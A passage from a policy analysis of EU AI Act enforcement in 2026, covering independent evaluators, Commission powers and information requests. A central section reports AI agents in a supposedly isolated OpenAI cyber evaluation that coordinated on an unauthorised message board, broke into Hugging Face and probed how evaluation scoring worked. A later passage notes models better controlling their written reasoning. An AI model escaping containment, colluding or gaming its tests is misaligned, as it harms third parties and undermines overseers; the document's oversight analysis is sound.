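The second exemption is necessary because few organisations can test a frontier model for, say, radiological risks. But a provider could also fail to find an evaluator because it started searching too late or offered too little time. The AI Office can check the provider's justification by asking whom it approached, when, and on what terms. A provider without an outside evaluation should normally also need a wider safety margin.

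To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider or its associated companies, and the provider must not control its conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how much money creates dependence. A fee of EUR 500,000 would be 1% of the yearly income of a firm that earns EUR 50 million, but half the income of a firm that earns EUR 1 million. The smaller firm would have far more reason to avoid a finding that could drive the client away.

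The AI Office is developing a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by 19 of the 20 organisations it had invited. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, says evaluators should have expertise in the risk and skill in testing, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised some concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

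Scoring evaluators on their independence works better than a simple yes or no, since most specialist firms will depend on the industry to some degree. If the scheme added the scores for independence and skill together, high skill could offset an evaluator's financial dependence on the company it tests. A separate minimum for each score would prevent that.

After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

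- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, if there is one
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards

The provider must publish its criteria for selecting applicants. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators for their findings. The protection against retaliation has conditions, for instance that evaluators do not deliberately misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone.

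Evaluators also have to follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days, or about six weeks. The delay gives the provider time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but six weeks is long compared with the time between models. If an evaluator had reported a flaw in GPT-6 Astra on 8 October, five weeks after its release, OpenAI could have delayed publication until 19 November. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers might have learned of the flaw only after GPT-6 Astra had been replaced.

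Experts favoured this kind of scrutiny before the Code existed. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 possible measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and bias and discrimination. The ranges below show the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

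| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Sharing information on safety incidents and security threats | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

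These figures measure experts' opinions rather than results. Only 7.9% of the sample worked in industry, compared with 40.8% in academia and 39.5% in non-profit organisations, so few respondents came from the companies that would have to carry out the measures. Several of the researchers who ran the survey worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that outside audits could work under those conditions, but it can't show whether the conditions exist in the EU.

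### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested many of these rules at once. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that AI agents powered by two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running the agents in a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

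OpenAI investigated the incident, and METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined it separately. All three published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

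If the models had a Model Report, an incident like this would be a clear reason to update it. Even if the models had not been released, a signatory would have to consider whether the attack cast doubt on its Framework or its reports on similar models already on the market. The attack raises questions about almost every stage of the assessment.

| Part of the assessment | What the attack calls into question | What the provider should do |
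|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Scenarios about one model acting alone don't cover hundreds of agents working together | Add scenarios in which agents share information and divide up an attack |
| Model evaluations | Agents that investigate the scoring may get results that don't reflect the skill being tested | Read the records of earlier tests and repeat doubtful ones in a better-isolated environment |
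| Risk estimates | Loss of control had few real cases to learn from, and agents that communicate don't fail independently | Recalculate the probability without assuming independence |
| Safeguards | Isolation failed, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents | Test isolation and alarms as thoroughly as filters |
| Decision to accept the risk | The safety margin may have been too small | Apply the acceptance criteria again with the new evidence |

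Competitors would have to ask the same questions about similar models. A company can find a lot by asking them. Anthropic uncovered the breaches at three outside organisations by reviewing its own test records.

Little is public about how OpenAI informed the EU. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before the incidents became public and would send more information, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials did not give dates or describe these contacts as serious incident reports under the Code. If the five-day deadline applied and OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, its initial report was due by 25 July. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed one by then.

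### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the attack ended. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office discusses a provider's practices with the company. If these are not enough, the European Commission can take stronger steps:

- request information and documents
- request access to a model and evaluate it
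- require the provider to reduce a risk
- request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- impose a fine

An evaluation is the most direct check on a provider's claims. For example, the AI Office could repeat a cyber test from a Model Report with more attempts and better tools to see whether the model still stays below the reported risk tier. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient. A well-supported complaint from a company that builds on the model can also give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

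The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than EUR 9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Mondaq reports that the same maximum applies to companies that ignore an information request, give misleading answers or obstruct an evaluation.

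Restricting a model could cost a company more than a fine would. Suppose a provider has a yearly turnover of EUR 20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, and all of its EU sales depend on one model. The largest possible fine would be EUR 600 million. Withdrawing the model from the EU would cost about EUR 577 million in lost sales over the first six weeks, and the losses would continue until the model returned. But neither fines nor restrictions work well once people have downloaded the model's weights.

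### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 26 August, a Commission spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date of 29 August for the first requests is therefore too late. It probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, which was published that weekend according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

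Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies because they had not published the required summaries or taken part in the compliance dialogues. Mätzler similarly reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

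The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge a company's compliance by whether it received a request.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report, on 14 October, that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

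The Scientific Panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, advises the AI Office on systemic risks and methods of assessment. The panel has 60 members (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). Most work in universities, and all serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

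The panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* summarises what the companies had to answer:

- in which cases had their models breached containment?
- did any of these cases affect the EU?
- what had the companies changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result?

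These questions are good because they cover every breach, including those the companies had not chosen to publicise. In the last one, the Commission also asks for the kind of reassessment that Measure 7.6 requires. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). One example is OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra can better control its written reasoning.

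Neither company's replies were public by late November. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel began planning longer-term work on evaluations and on all four specified risks.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Office can act on these incidents. They argue that the Act covers models on the market but not models that a company is still testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

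The lawyers can cite the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A model's escape doesn't obviously end that exclusion, because the company never decided to offer the model to anyone. The Commission's position makes practical sense, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale, but the official's reported statement doesn't identify any wording in the Act that supports it.

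The Commission has a stronger argument when a tested model is closely related to one already on the market. Article 55 also covers risks from development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model when its provider trains it further. A provider could therefore be responsible for an incident with an unreleased version because an earlier version is already on the market. This argument would not cover an entirely new model, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

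OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, which applies throughout a model's life, including development, so they have promised to track and report serious incidents before release as well. That promise gives the AI Office a good reason to ask questions, but a voluntary code can't extend the Commission's power to fine a company beyond what the Act allows.

### Is enforcement too weak or too heavy?

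The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained in July that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence". The criticism was partly premature, since the Commission could not yet impose fines. A day after Soares reported the complaint, Commission officials said they were in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Other critics worry more about enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber risk models, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. In November, The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They want the Commission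 to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want it to verify companies' claims about training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

How much the AI Office can verify depends on its staff. In July 2026 it had 145 employees, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, a Commission official told Soares. If the Code's safety chapter applies to between 5 and 15 companies, as its drafters expected, the safety team has roughly three to eight people per company. That may be enough to read a Model Report carefully, but probably not to repeat its main tests for each new release. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

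Opposition to heavier enforcement comes mainly from the United States. When the Commission announced that it would fine Google EUR 890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading model providers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke the same reaction.

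A stronger objection is that enforcement could discourage openness. Much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents comes from the companies' own reports. If only companies that search their records and publish what they find face investigation, others have less reason to start looking. The AI Office can reduce this problem by asking all the leading providers the same questions about past breaches, and by treating late discovery or concealment more severely than prompt disclosure.

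Critics who want more enforcement have the stronger case so far. By late November 2026, the only formal steps the Commission had made public were requests for information. It had not announced an evaluation of its own, a restriction or a fine. Starting with requests was reasonable in the first four months, especially while the Act's reach is in dispute. But the answers come from the companies under investigation, and the AI Office can check the most important ones only by testing the models or having independent evaluators test them.
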